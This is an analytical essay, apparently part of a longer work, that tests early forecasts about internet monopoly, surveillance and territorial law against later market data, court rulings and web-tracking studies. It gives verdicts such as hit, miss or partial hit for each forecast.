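In *Shaping the Web* (2000), an article on the politics of search engines, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum identified two points at which a search engine could keep users from finding a site. Its software finds pages largely by following links, so a page that few others link to may never get into the index. In 1999 no engine covered more than about a sixth of the web. The engine then ranks the pages it has found, and most people look only at the first few results.

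Introna and Nissenbaum expected popular and wealthy sites to do best in both indexing and ranking, because those sites attracted more links and could pay for expert help or better placement. They doubted that competition would solve the problem, because users could not see which pages a search engine left out and so could not judge it well. They recommended that companies disclose how they rank pages and that governments support alternatives.

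Their reasoning fits well with Shirky's. If an engine ranks pages by links, popular pages become easier to find and then collect more links. But popularity is a rough sign of quality, and a ranking that ignored it could be worse for users. The argument was about bias in the results and would hold even with several rival engines, so it does not explain why one company would end up with most searches.

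### Software as a kind of law

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the most general account of how such companies govern people. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that behaviour is regulated by law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means software. One of his examples was America Online, whose software limited chat rooms to 23 people. This prevented subscribers from gathering a crowd to complain about the company, although no law prohibited it.

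As Musiani notes, William Mitchell had used the phrase "code is law" in 1995, and the law professor Joel Reidenberg developed a similar argument in 1998. Lessig added a forecast of how the code would change. He expected businesses to build identification into a network that had originally lacked it, because sellers wanted to know who their customers were and whether they could pay. Governments would then find it much easier to regulate people, and could do so through the companies that wrote the software. He thought the net would become a highly effective tool of control unless citizens acted to prevent it.

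This contradicts Johnson and Post, who had expected territorial law to fail because nobody could tell where users were. Lessig replied in effect that their premise was true of the software of 1996, which programmers could rewrite. Agre also attacked their forecast, arguing that a company that needs worldwide sales to cover its costs has to operate in every large country, and so has to obey the law in all of them. However, Musiani cites Tim Wu's argument that interest groups also design code to escape the burden of legal rules, which counts against any claim that code always favours control.

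In *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain called the personal computer "generative" because it would run anyone's programs without the manufacturer's permission. That freedom had produced both the web browser and the virus. Agre had noted ten years earlier that PCs were easy to infect because their designers had expected people to use them in isolation. Zittrain predicted that owners, tired of viruses and fraud, would move to "tethered appliances", devices that the manufacturer continues to control after selling them, such as the first iPhone.

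Zittrain warned that governments could then use that control. In 2006, after the satellite television company EchoStar lost a patent case, a court in Texas ordered it to switch off the recording function in machines its customers already had at home. An appeals court suspended the order, but the order showed that a manufacturer could take away part of a product years after the sale.

His account of people's motives is less well supported than his account of control. Many people may have bought smartphones because they were useful and fitted in a pocket, without thinking about viruses, so the outcome he feared could arrive for reasons he had not described. Apple's App Store, which opened a few months after the book was published, also fell between his two categories, because anyone could write a program for it but Apple could refuse to sell it.

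### Lynch's report of 1993

*Accessibility and Integrity of Networked Information Collections* (1993) contained several of these ideas before most people had heard of the web. Clifford Lynch, a specialist in library computing, wrote the report for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. David Rosenthal's *A Prophet Of The Web* (2025) compares passages from the report with later events.

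Rosenthal credits Lynch with four successes. Lynch warned that within a few years people might see the internet as a "net of a million lies", a phrase from a Vernor Vinge novel. He predicted that access to the network would become commonplace over the next decade or so, but that much of the information on it would not be affordable, which Rosenthal connects with paywalls. He explained that as publishers licensed access to libraries instead of selling them copies, a library that refused a price increase could lose the old issues along with the new ones. Finally, he expected companies to collect data on people's searches and reading habits, combine it with other records and use it for targeted advertising.

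The forecast about advertising is the most impressive, because Lynch reasoned from an existing practice. Companies were combining credit, employment and medical data, and he expected a similar market in data about people's information-seeking to develop in the 1990s. He was less accurate about who would profit. He thought libraries short of money might have to consider selling data on their readers. Google, which Rosenthal points out grew out of Stanford's digital library project, did it on a vast scale.

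Rosenthal's comparison is incomplete. He presents four examples "out of many" and lists no failures, although he calls Lynch "insufficiently pessimistic" and notes that the flood of lies took longer than a few years to arrive. Lynch's passage on licences also drew heavily on what he could already observe, since publishers were using those contracts in 1993. He still did better than most people who wrote about the information superhighway that year, by reading contracts and asking what a computer could count.

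### Eight forecasts from the analysts

In the table below, A stands for analyst. The last column interprets what would refute each claim.

| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Organisations redesign everyday activities so that computers can record them, and many separate bodies hold the records | Agre | None | Most activities leave no such record, or one body holds nearly all of them |
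| A2 | Cheap information leads to global monopolies, each focused on one activity | Agre | None | Markets stay divided, or the winners spread into many activities |
| A3 | Competition between incompatible standards or networks ends with one lasting winner | Agre, following Katz and Shapiro | None | Incompatible rivals coexist for decades, or newcomers often overturn the leader |
| A4 | Attention stays highly unequal even where anyone can publish | Shirky | None | Attention becomes more even as the number of sites grows |
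| A5 | Businesses and governments rebuild the net so that they can identify and regulate its users | Lessig | None | Most people remain anonymous and beyond the reach of law |
| A6 | Search engines favour popular and wealthy sites, and competition does not correct this | Introna and Nissenbaum | None | Small sites are as easy to find, or users leave biased engines |
| A7 | Fear of viruses and fraud moves people from open computers to devices that manufacturers control | Zittrain | None | Most people use devices that run any program, or move for other reasons |
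| A8 | Companies collect, combine and sell records of what people search for and read | Lynch | 1990s | No large market in such records develops |

Amplification is not in the table because almost any outcome would fit it. Agre proposed both A1 and A2, but they are in tension. If a few monopolies handle most of what people do, they will also hold most of the records, so the "many separate bodies" in A1 will become a few very large ones.

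## Did control of the internet concentrate?

Control concentrated in most of the large online markets, though by very different amounts. The table gives recent figures for five of them.

| Market | What the share measures | Date | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Visits that search engines send to websites, worldwide | October 2026 | Google 91% |
| Advertising | All advertising spending outside China | 2025 | Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta (Facebook's), more than half between them |
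| Online retail | Online sales in the United States | 2025 | Amazon about 40% |
| App stores | Mobile devices in use in the United Kingdom | 2025 | Apple and Google together 90% to 100% |
| Cloud hosting | Worldwide spending on rented computing | Third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |

The search figure comes from the web analytics company StatCounter, as cited in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). The research firms WARC, eMarketer and Synergy estimated the advertising, retail and cloud hosting shares, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated the mobile device share.

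Google's average annual share of the search market has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for search, calculated from the March 2026 shares listed by Search Engine Journal, is about 8,130 out of 10,000. StatCounter probably undercounts China, since it gives the Chinese search engine Baidu only 0.55% of the world market, and it excludes questions that people put to chatbots.

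Amazon has 40% of American online sales but only a little over 6% of all retail sales, because online sales are about 16% of the total. Which figure matters depends on whether sellers could switch to physical shops if Amazon raised its fees.

If the remaining suppliers are all small, cloud hosting scores only about 1,450 on the index, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the CMA found that fewer than 1% of British customers changed cloud supplier in a year. A company with 29% of a market can have considerable power over customers who find it too expensive to leave.

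### Attention and infrastructure

Several forecasts were about attention rather than sales. McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, studied attention through the links people post. They collected more than six billion Reddit comments going back to 2006, which contained over a billion links, and 11.8 billion Twitter posts from 2011 on. One measure was the number of different websites in a random sample of links. On Reddit, this number fell from about 20 per 100 links to about five over a decade, they write in *We spent six years scouring billions of links and found the web* (The Conversation).

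Open Forum's *The endangered species of the internet* (2021) reports that ten popular domains received 60% to 70% of the attention on these services, and that only 3% of the domains that first appeared in 2015 were still active, against nearly 40% of those from 2006. The gap is more striking because the younger sites had had less time to fail. Part of it may reflect the starting date, because the sites people were already linking to in 2006 probably included many established ones.

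McCarthy and colleagues found that a new kind of service commonly attracts many competitors before one of them comes to dominate. Their study is good evidence that fewer companies carry what people share. It is weak evidence that fewer people create it, because the study counts links by domain, and all links to YouTube count toward one domain even though millions of people make the videos.

In *The Internet Trap* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Hindman argued that large sites pull ahead because they can afford faster servers and constant experiments on their users, and small improvements accumulate. When Google slowed its results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds in one experiment, people made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches. Hindman wrote that a site's ability to bring people back works like compound interest. If two sites start with equal audiences and one grows 0.1% a day faster, its audience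 will be 44% larger after a year and more than 38 times as large after ten.

Hindman also used audience data from 100 American local markets and found that local news sites received only about 0.5% of page views in a typical market. This seriously weakens Benkler's hope that moderately popular sites would pass good material up to more popular ones, since very few people were looking at them. Hindman's argument explains how a leader pulls ahead better than how long it stays ahead, because compound growth can't continue for long once nearly everyone in a market is a customer.

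The physical network became more concentrated too. Craig Labovitz and colleagues measured traffic at 110 network operators for two years and found that half of all traffic came from thousands of networks in 2007 but from about 150 by 2009 (*Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, 2010). Giovane Moura and colleagues studied a different layer, the servers that look up Dutch and New Zealand web addresses, and found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Cloudflare sent more than 30% of the requests (*Clouding up the Internet*, 2020). Neither study measured power directly, but both show that a network without a central computer can still depend on a few companies, as Agre had argued.

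### Two answers about the long tail

In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested Chris Anderson's forecast. Over three months on Rhapsody, a subscription music service with more than a million tracks, the top 10% of tracks received 78% of plays, and the top 1% received 32%. She and a colleague had also found that, in American video sales from 2000 to 2005, the number of titles selling only a few copies a week almost doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled. Even customers who explored obscure titles spent most of their time on hits.

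Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith had reached a much more favourable result for books in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003). Amazon publishes each book's sales rank but not its sales, so they used one publisher's figures to estimate how sales fall with rank. They concluded that about 40% of Amazon's book sales in 2000 were of titles outside the top 100,000, roughly the number a very large bookshop could stock. A 2010 follow-up estimated the share at about 37% in 2008, but it used a different method, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

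Elberse and Brynjolfsson's group disagreed mainly because Elberse counted hits as a percentage of the catalogue, while Brynjolfsson's group counted them as a fixed number of titles. Under the 1/rank pattern, they can both be right. When a catalogue grows from 1,000 titles to a million, the top ten titles' share of sales falls by about half. But the top 1% grows from ten titles to 10,000, and its share rises from 39% to 68%. Anderson made this point in reply to Elberse, noting that the top 1% of Rhapsody's catalogue was more than 10,000 tracks.

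A fixed number is the fairer test of Anderson's forecast, which was about products that shops had no room for, but a percentage is more useful to musicians who want to know their chances of being heard. The data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, and nobody played 45.6 million of them.

The best evidence that the internet itself changed demand comes from a retailer that sold the same women's clothes at the same prices through a catalogue and a website. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Duncan Simester reported in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (2011) that the top 20% of products made up about 80% of catalogue sales but about 72% of online sales. Online search and recommendations seem to have helped people find less popular items. The shift towards niche products was modest, and the same retailer received the revenue from both popular and niche items.

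### What the American courts found

A company can keep its position by pleasing customers or by blocking rivals, and market shares cannot show which. Courts have examined this using sworn testimony and internal documents, so their findings are unusually good evidence, although each finding applies only to the market the plaintiffs defined.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. The Department of Justice's appeal brief (2026) stresses the court's finding that these contracts closed off about half of the market. Rivals therefore received fewer searches and had less data to improve their products, which then attracted even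 fewer users. The court also found that Google had raised the price of text advertisements without worrying about competitors' prices.

The brief comes from one side of the case, and Google disputes its conclusion. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argues that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have the best search engine and also pay to keep rivals from getting enough data to build a better one.

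Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data and supply search results to competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and a group of states appealed in February, as Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. The states want to ban all payments for default placement. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

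The second Google case concerned the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. When a reader opens a news page, the publisher's ad server decides which advertisement to show. It can offer the space on an exchange, where advertisers' buying tools bid in an instant auction. Google owned the leading ad server (DFP), an exchange (AdX) and a very popular buying tool. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the server to the exchange, so publishers who wanted AdX's bidders had to use DFP. Google was able to keep AdX's fee at 20% of each sale for years.

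Google's role in ad tech is close to what Gates called a universal middleman, and publishers could not easily refuse its terms. But on September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected the government's request to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, according to the order quoted in PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. Google must instead connect its tools to competing ones and stop favouring its own exchange. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) complains that these rules last six years instead of the 15 the plaintiffs wanted, and that the judge rejected almost all their proposals to prevent retaliation. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory in a press release. Nobody can yet tell who is right, because the rules have barely begun to operate and Google is appealing.

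Meta won its case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused it of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled on November 18, 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought the apps.

The result depended on how the market was defined. The FTC had defined it as "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, was spent looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) quotes his description of a market "with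 apps surging and receding". The FTC has appealed, and outside groups were still filing arguments in August 2026.

The ruling is strong evidence against a permanent monopoly in social networking. It is weaker evidence about platform power, because a small business that finds its customers on Instagram may have to accept Meta's terms even if those customers also watch TikTok. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

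### Leaders that fell, and challengers that rose

Anyone who wrote in 2005 that no internet company stays on top had good evidence. Yahoo was worth about $125 billion in early 2000, and Verizon bought its main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. News Corporation bought MySpace, then the largest social network, for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million six years later. The law professor Tim Wu recalls that such collapses persuaded people that a five-year-old firm was likely to fail soon and that competition was always "one click away". Wu argues that this stopped being true when Google, Facebook and Amazon passed that age and kept growing, but that American regulators continued to act as if it were still true.

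Wu goes too far when he adds that serious challengers stopped appearing. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021, in a market where Facebook had seemed safe. It succeeded partly because its software picks videos from strangers, so a new user can enjoy it without having friends there. Facebook's network effect had protected it by giving people a reason to stay where their friends were, but that reason mattered much less once people came mainly to be entertained. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was also rich enough to spend heavily on advertising, including on Facebook. TikTok's success is therefore better evidence that a wealthy company can enter the market than that anyone can.

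Chatbots are a more recent threat to search. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI figures cited by Searchlab. Google's share of conventional search has hardly moved, but it would stay the same even if people took half their questions to chatbots. Google has responded by putting AI-written summaries above its results, and ProMarket reports that more than 43% of searches returned one by May 2026. According to Searchlab, 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click. The 91% figure probably overstates Google's hold on people looking for information, while the websites that depend on Google for visitors may be in a weaker position than before.

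The judges in both Google cases considered AI when they refused to order a break-up. Montoya objects that Google has grown stronger so far, and that Judge Brinkema accepted that AI had made less difference to advertising than to search. The evidence so far supports this objection more strongly for advertising than for search.

Many people outside the large companies also gained. Independent sellers account for about 62% of the items sold on Amazon. YouTube announced in 2025 that it had paid more than $100 billion to creators, musicians and media companies over four years. Few of those sellers could have reached a national market in 1995, and hardly any of the creators could have got on television. But the FTC alleges that many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue, including fees for advertising, storage and delivery. Some of that pays for services they would need anyway, such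 as warehouse space, so not all of it reflects Amazon's power.

Consumers probably gained the most relative to what they paid. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large samples of Americans how much money they would accept to give up various services. The median was $17,530 a year for search engines, but only roughly $40 to $50 a month for Facebook. The search figure covers all search engines together, so it does not show what Google adds over Bing. Even so, a forecast that treated concentration as simply a loss for users would be wrong.

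### AOL Time Warner and the expected winners

In January 2000, McChesney and Schiller's forecast about media conglomerates appeared to come true. AOL, the largest American internet provider, agreed to merge with Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines, television channels and cable lines. No company was better placed to control the internet, if control depended on owning both the content and the lines that carried it.

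AOL's shareholders received 55% of the merged company, although AOL had only about a fifth of Time Warner's revenue. When the merger closed in January 2001, the dot-com companies that bought much of AOL's advertising were failing. AOL's main business, dial-up subscriptions, was also in danger, because customers who moved to broadband could connect through a cable or telephone company without AOL. In 2002 the company reported a loss of nearly $99 billion, then the largest in American corporate history. That year AOL also hired Google to supply its search results, which gave Google access to tens of millions of users.

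Other conglomerates also failed online, which makes it harder to attribute the failed merger to bad management or bad timing alone. Disney closed its web portal, Go.com, in 2001, and MySpace declined under News Corporation. These companies had the money and the television channels that McChesney and Schiller thought would be decisive.

The critics were right that large, profit-seeking owners would come to dominate the internet, but they expected those owners to be traditional media companies. Of the firms that won, Google, Facebook and Amazon were founded between 1994 and 2004, and none began with a film library or a cable network. Apple and Microsoft were older, but their strength was in computing. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, more than four times Disney's. YouTube had about 13% of American television viewing in mid-2025, more than any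 traditional media company.

Regulators attached conditions to the merger that addressed the danger critics had described. The FTC required AOL Time Warner to open its cable lines to competing internet providers, and the Federal Communications Commission restricted its plans for instant messaging. But these conditions do not explain why the forecast failed. AOL Time Warner declined for other reasons, and Disney and News Corporation failed online without any such conditions.

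### Was concentration avoidable?

The strongest case that policy made a difference is in advertising technology. Google acquired its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), by buying DoubleClick, the leading supplier, for $3.1 billion. The FTC cleared the deal in December 2007 by four votes to one. If the FTC had blocked it, Google would still have had far more advertisers than anyone else, but it would have had to build or buy another ad server before it could tie those advertisers to a server of its own.

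The FTC also let Facebook buy Instagram for about $1 billion and WhatsApp for about $19 billion. An independent Instagram might have become a serious competitor, or it might have failed for lack of money and staff. Boasberg's ruling does not settle this, because he decided only whether Meta has a monopoly today. Blocking both deals would probably have left at least one more large company in social media and messaging, but not the thousands of small ones the libertarians imagined.

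Concentration in search was harder to prevent. Google already had about 90% of the world market in 2010, and it got there mostly with its own product. An earlier ban on exclusive default contracts would have given competitors more searches to learn from. But the European Union has for years required Google to offer Android users a choice of search engine. Google still has about 90% of European searches, which suggests that mild remedies achieve little once one company dominates a market.

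China's internet markets also became concentrated, around Baidu, Alibaba and WeChat, even though the government kept out most American platforms. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese state also favoured some domestic companies. But it suggests that policy has more influence over which companies win, and how they are allowed to treat people, than over whether a few large companies dominate.

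### Ten forecasts scored

Sudheer Chava and colleagues found in *Creative Destruction? Impact of E-Commerce on the Retail Sector* (2022) that when a large online retailer opened warehouses, nearby shops lost sales, and small and young ones became more likely to close. This supports the direction of Sclove's forecast about shops, but it does not test the chain reaction of closures he described. About 84% of American retail sales still happen offline, so that chain reaction has been much weaker than he feared.

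The verdict on McChesney and Schiller is stricter than the one on Monberg. Monberg named similar winners but gets a partial hit for also making a broader claim about commercial pressure, which was largely right. C1 is only about which companies would take over. Someone who gives credit for the general expectation of corporate control could reasonably raise the verdict on McChesney and Schiller to a partial hit.

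| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Technology keeps turning monopolies into competitive markets | Dyson and colleagues | Miss | AOL and others fell, but Google has held about 90% of search since 2010, and two companies control nearly all phones |
| L4 | Networks of equals with no centre replace the mass media by 2004 | Gilder | Miss | Anyone can publish, but mostly through a few companies' services, and television survived the deadline |
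| O3 | One or a few sellers win each market and keep prices low | Kelly | Partial hit | He was right about winners and about free services for consumers, but advertisers and publishers paid more |
| O5 | Demand shifts from hits to niches | Anderson | Partial hit | Niche books and clothes gained sales online, but most obscure titles sell little and the retailers gained more than the producers |
| O8 | Companies race to own key data, and the winners gain a lasting advantage | O'Reilly | Hit | The search court found this mechanism at work, though Google was already strong when he wrote in 2005 |
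| C1 | Media and telecommunications conglomerates take over the net | McChesney, Schiller | Miss | Newer companies and computer firms won, while AOL Time Warner, Disney and News Corporation failed online |
| C3 | Online shopping closes local shops, and a few large companies dominate it | Sclove | Partial hit | Amazon has about 40% of American online sales and some shops closed, but the predicted chain reaction was weak |
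| A2 | Cheap information leads to global monopolies, each focused on one activity | Agre | Partial hit | Global giants emerged, but Google and Amazon spread into many activities |
| A3 | Competition between incompatible networks ends with one lasting winner | Agre, following Katz and Shapiro | Partial hit | This fits search, but Apple and Google have shared the phone market for over a decade, and TikTok broke into social media |
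| A4 | Attention stays highly unequal even where anyone can publish | Shirky | Hit | Links and page views went increasingly to a few sites, though ranking software now does much of what he attributed to readers |

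## Were people watched and governed online?

Companies now record much of what people do online. Governments use those records and make the companies obey national laws. Barlow and May expected close to the opposite, although encryption protected some of what they cared about.

### How tracking spread

Most web tracking depends on third parties, meaning companies other than the one whose site a person is visiting. A news page, for example, may have the browser fetch an advertisement from an advertising company's server. The server can reply with a cookie, a small file with an identification number. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back whenever another page loads something from the same company, so the company knows that the same browser visited both pages.

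Lerner, Simpson and colleagues (2016) measured how third-party tracking grew from 1996 to 2016 in *Internet Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Trackers*. They loaded old copies of about 500 popular sites for each year from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and reconstructed the cookies the pages would have set. They had no ranking of 500 sites for the early years, so they used the sites that computer scientists linked to most often from their personal pages. In the early 2000s, about 5% of the sites contacted at least five third parties, and by 2016 nearly 40% did. The share of sites with any tracker rose from under 5% in 1998 to at least 75% in 2016, according to USA Today's *75 per cent of the world’s most popular websites track users* (2016).

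The archive held only 53% of the trackers that the team found on live sites in 2016, and changes in how it saved pages may explain part of the rise in the last two years. But it held all 20 of the most common trackers, which matter most for working out who could follow people. In the early 2000s no tracker was on more than 10% of the sites. Google Analytics, which counts a site's visitors, was later on about a third of them. That share overstates what Google could see, because the service recognised visitors only within one site, though Lerner and colleagues pointed out that Google could have changed this overnight.

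Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University took a much larger sample in January 2016. Their automated browsers visited the home pages of the million most popular sites, of which 917,261 loaded. They found more than 81,000 third parties on at least two sites each, but only 123 were on more than 1% of sites. Google owned the five most common. Counting only home pages also understates tracking. When the browsers visited four more pages on each of the top 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties rose from 22 to 34.

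The newest comparable measurement is *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, 2026). It tested 10,000 globally popular sites from computers in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, accepting cookies where a site asked. Depending on the country, 68% to 71% of the sites loaded at least one third-party tracker. HTTP Archive's *Privacy*, part of an annual survey of the web, found trackers on 75% of pages in 2025, with Google on 61% and Facebook on 22%. The surveys used different lists of sites and definitions of a tracker, so they cannot show whether tracking has fallen slightly since 2016, but it has probably stopped spreading quickly.

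Counting sites does not show how much any company learns about a person. *Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) combined a month of browsing by 1,134 Americans in June 2022 with automatic scans of the sites they visited. More than 99% of these people encountered a tracker. Typically, 242 organisations could follow a person, and a single organisation, usually Google, could see 54% of that person's visits. The scans covered about three quarters of visits and no mobile apps. They measured what companies could see, which may be more than the companies recorded.

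Browser makers could have prevented much of this tracking. Brave, Firefox and Safari restricted third-party cookies, but Google repeatedly postponed its plan to block them and then kept them in Chrome (HTTP Archive, 2025). Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it had a reason to hesitate that the others lacked.

### What the companies keep

Platforms also collect a great deal of data on their own services. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Amazon and TikTok's owner, to explain what they did with personal data. According to the FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), many of them gathered data on both users and non-users and could keep it indefinitely. Many also bought data from brokers, including household income and location. When users asked for their data to be deleted, some companies removed only the identifying details. Companies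 often could not list every kind of data they collected or everyone they shared it with.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the staff report, but not every finding applies to all nine companies. *The FTC’s Social Media Data Practices Report Is a House of Cards* (2024), a rebuttal from the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes that platforms surveil their users and that most secretly share data with advertisers. The objection about sharing is partly fair, because a platform can let an advertiser reach a group of people without revealing who they are. Whether to call the data collection surveillance is mostly a question of vocabulary, but the companies' own answers are good evidence that they collected the data.

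Lynch had forecast that a market in reading and search records would develop in the 1990s, and it had begun by 1999. That year the advertising company DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held records of Americans' catalogue purchases, and planned to combine those records with its own records of web browsing. DoubleClick dropped the plan in 2000 after protests. The large market came later than Lynch expected, since so few sites had trackers in 1998.

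### From company records to government records

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, though not what people said. Under a programme called PRISM, it obtained e-mails and other data on foreign targets from nine internet companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The NSA and its British counterpart also tapped the links between Google's data centres and used one of Google's cookies to pick out individual people's computers. Lessig had expected governments to regulate people through the identification systems that businesses built, and in this case intelligence agencies used those systems to watch people.

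Congress ended the mass collection of phone records in 2015, after a federal oversight board found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2024, Congress renewed the law that authorizes PRISM.

Agencies can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data sold on the open market. In a letter released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it was buying records of Americans' internet connections. The House of Representatives passed a bill that April to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

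Governments are exposed to commercial tracking too. *Tracking The Trackers* (2026) analysed the US Army's unclassified networks and found that tracker domains made up 192 of the 1,000 most requested addresses and received about 42% of the requests. The army could not keep advertising companies off its own network, so it was far from the all-seeing centre that people feared in the 1990s.

Winner had also predicted that people who knew about such records would become politically cautious. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% to 30% after the Snowden disclosures. This is decent evidence that some people avoided reading about sensitive subjects, but weak evidence of general caution, because people have since organised very large protests on platforms that record their activity.

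### Did territorial law fail?

In 1996 Barlow predicted that national barriers would work only for "a small time." The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (1999) mentions China's attempts to keep out western websites. Those attempts are still working thirty years after the Declaration. China has blocked Facebook since 2009 and every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019. Johnson and Post had suggested that filtering might make a country lose its place in global commerce, but China became the world's largest exporter of goods over the same thirty years.

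Barlow assumed that people would want whatever a filter blocked. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this by giving students at two Beijing universities free tools to get around China's internet filter. About half never activated them, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites unless the researchers first encouraged them to visit. After four months of encouragement, students kept visiting the sites. A filter that is easy to evade can therefore still work if most people don't try to evade it.

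Johnson and Post claimed that the internet was "destroying the link between geographical location" and four things: a government's power over what people do online, the effects of that behaviour, the legitimacy of local rules for global activity, and people's ability to know whose rules apply. A French court tested the first of these claims in 2000, when a judge ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell who was in France. Three experts, including Vinton Cerf, estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked users their nationality. Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions everywhere.

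Governments have since gone much further. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Irish regulators used it to fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024 for defying its orders, and restored access in October after the company complied and paid its fines. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to keep out children under 16.

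Territorial law now affects how some software works. Chouaki and colleagues examined a script from the Russian company Yandex that runs on hundreds of popular sites. It can identify a browser by its technical characteristics, without a cookie, but it skips one of these identification methods if it detects that the visitor is in the European Union. The researchers think data protection law is the likely reason. The FTC also noted that the nine companies did not automatically give Americans the rights that Europeans have under the GDPR.

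Goldsmith was right about what governments could do. He had argued in 1998 that sceptics exaggerated how much online dealings differed from other cross-border dealings, and underestimated existing legal tools. He and Tim Wu extended the argument in a 2006 book, *Who Controls the Internet?*, which Kerr (2007) called a "countermanifesto" to visions like Barlow's.

Post (2002) replied that settled legal principles could not resolve the conflicts between countries' laws, and later events partly support him. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled that people's right to have search results about them removed did not require Google to remove those results worldwide. A week and a half later it allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove unlawful posts worldwide. The third and fourth parts of the 1996 claim, about legitimacy and about knowing whose rules apply, therefore still have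 some merit, particularly for small sites that cannot afford lawyers in every country.

In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in the law that had provoked Barlow, but it relied on the First Amendment, so a territorial constitution protected speech online.

### Governed by companies

Johnson and Post had assumed that users could leave with their property. A case the *New York Times* reported in 2022 shows why this failed. A father in San Francisco photographed his son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Google closed his account, and he lost his e-mail, his contacts, years of photographs and his phone number. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

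Most closures are far less drastic, and many people would want a company to act on real evidence of abuse. But Google made the rule, judged the case and heard the appeal, and the father could not take his property elsewhere. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons for such decisions and a way to challenge them. This gives locked-in users some of the say Johnson and Post thought they should have.

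### What encryption and digital cash protected

May's tools succeeded more than this suggests. In 2015 fewer than half of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. By 2020 about 95% did. In 2016 WhatsApp, which then had about a billion users, finished encrypting all their messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The US government had also dropped most of its export controls on encryption by 2000, as activists like May had demanded.

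This encryption protects people against anyone who intercepts their traffic, including an internet provider or an agency tapping a cable, but not against the company at the other end. Nobody can read a Google search on its way to Google, but Google can read it on arrival, and trackers on the pages the person opens next can detect those visits. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read messages but can learn who writes to whom and when.

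May expected individuals to adopt encryption tools in defiance of large organisations. Most people instead got them when large companies switched them on by default, and governments can pressure companies. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored files from British users after the government reportedly demanded access.

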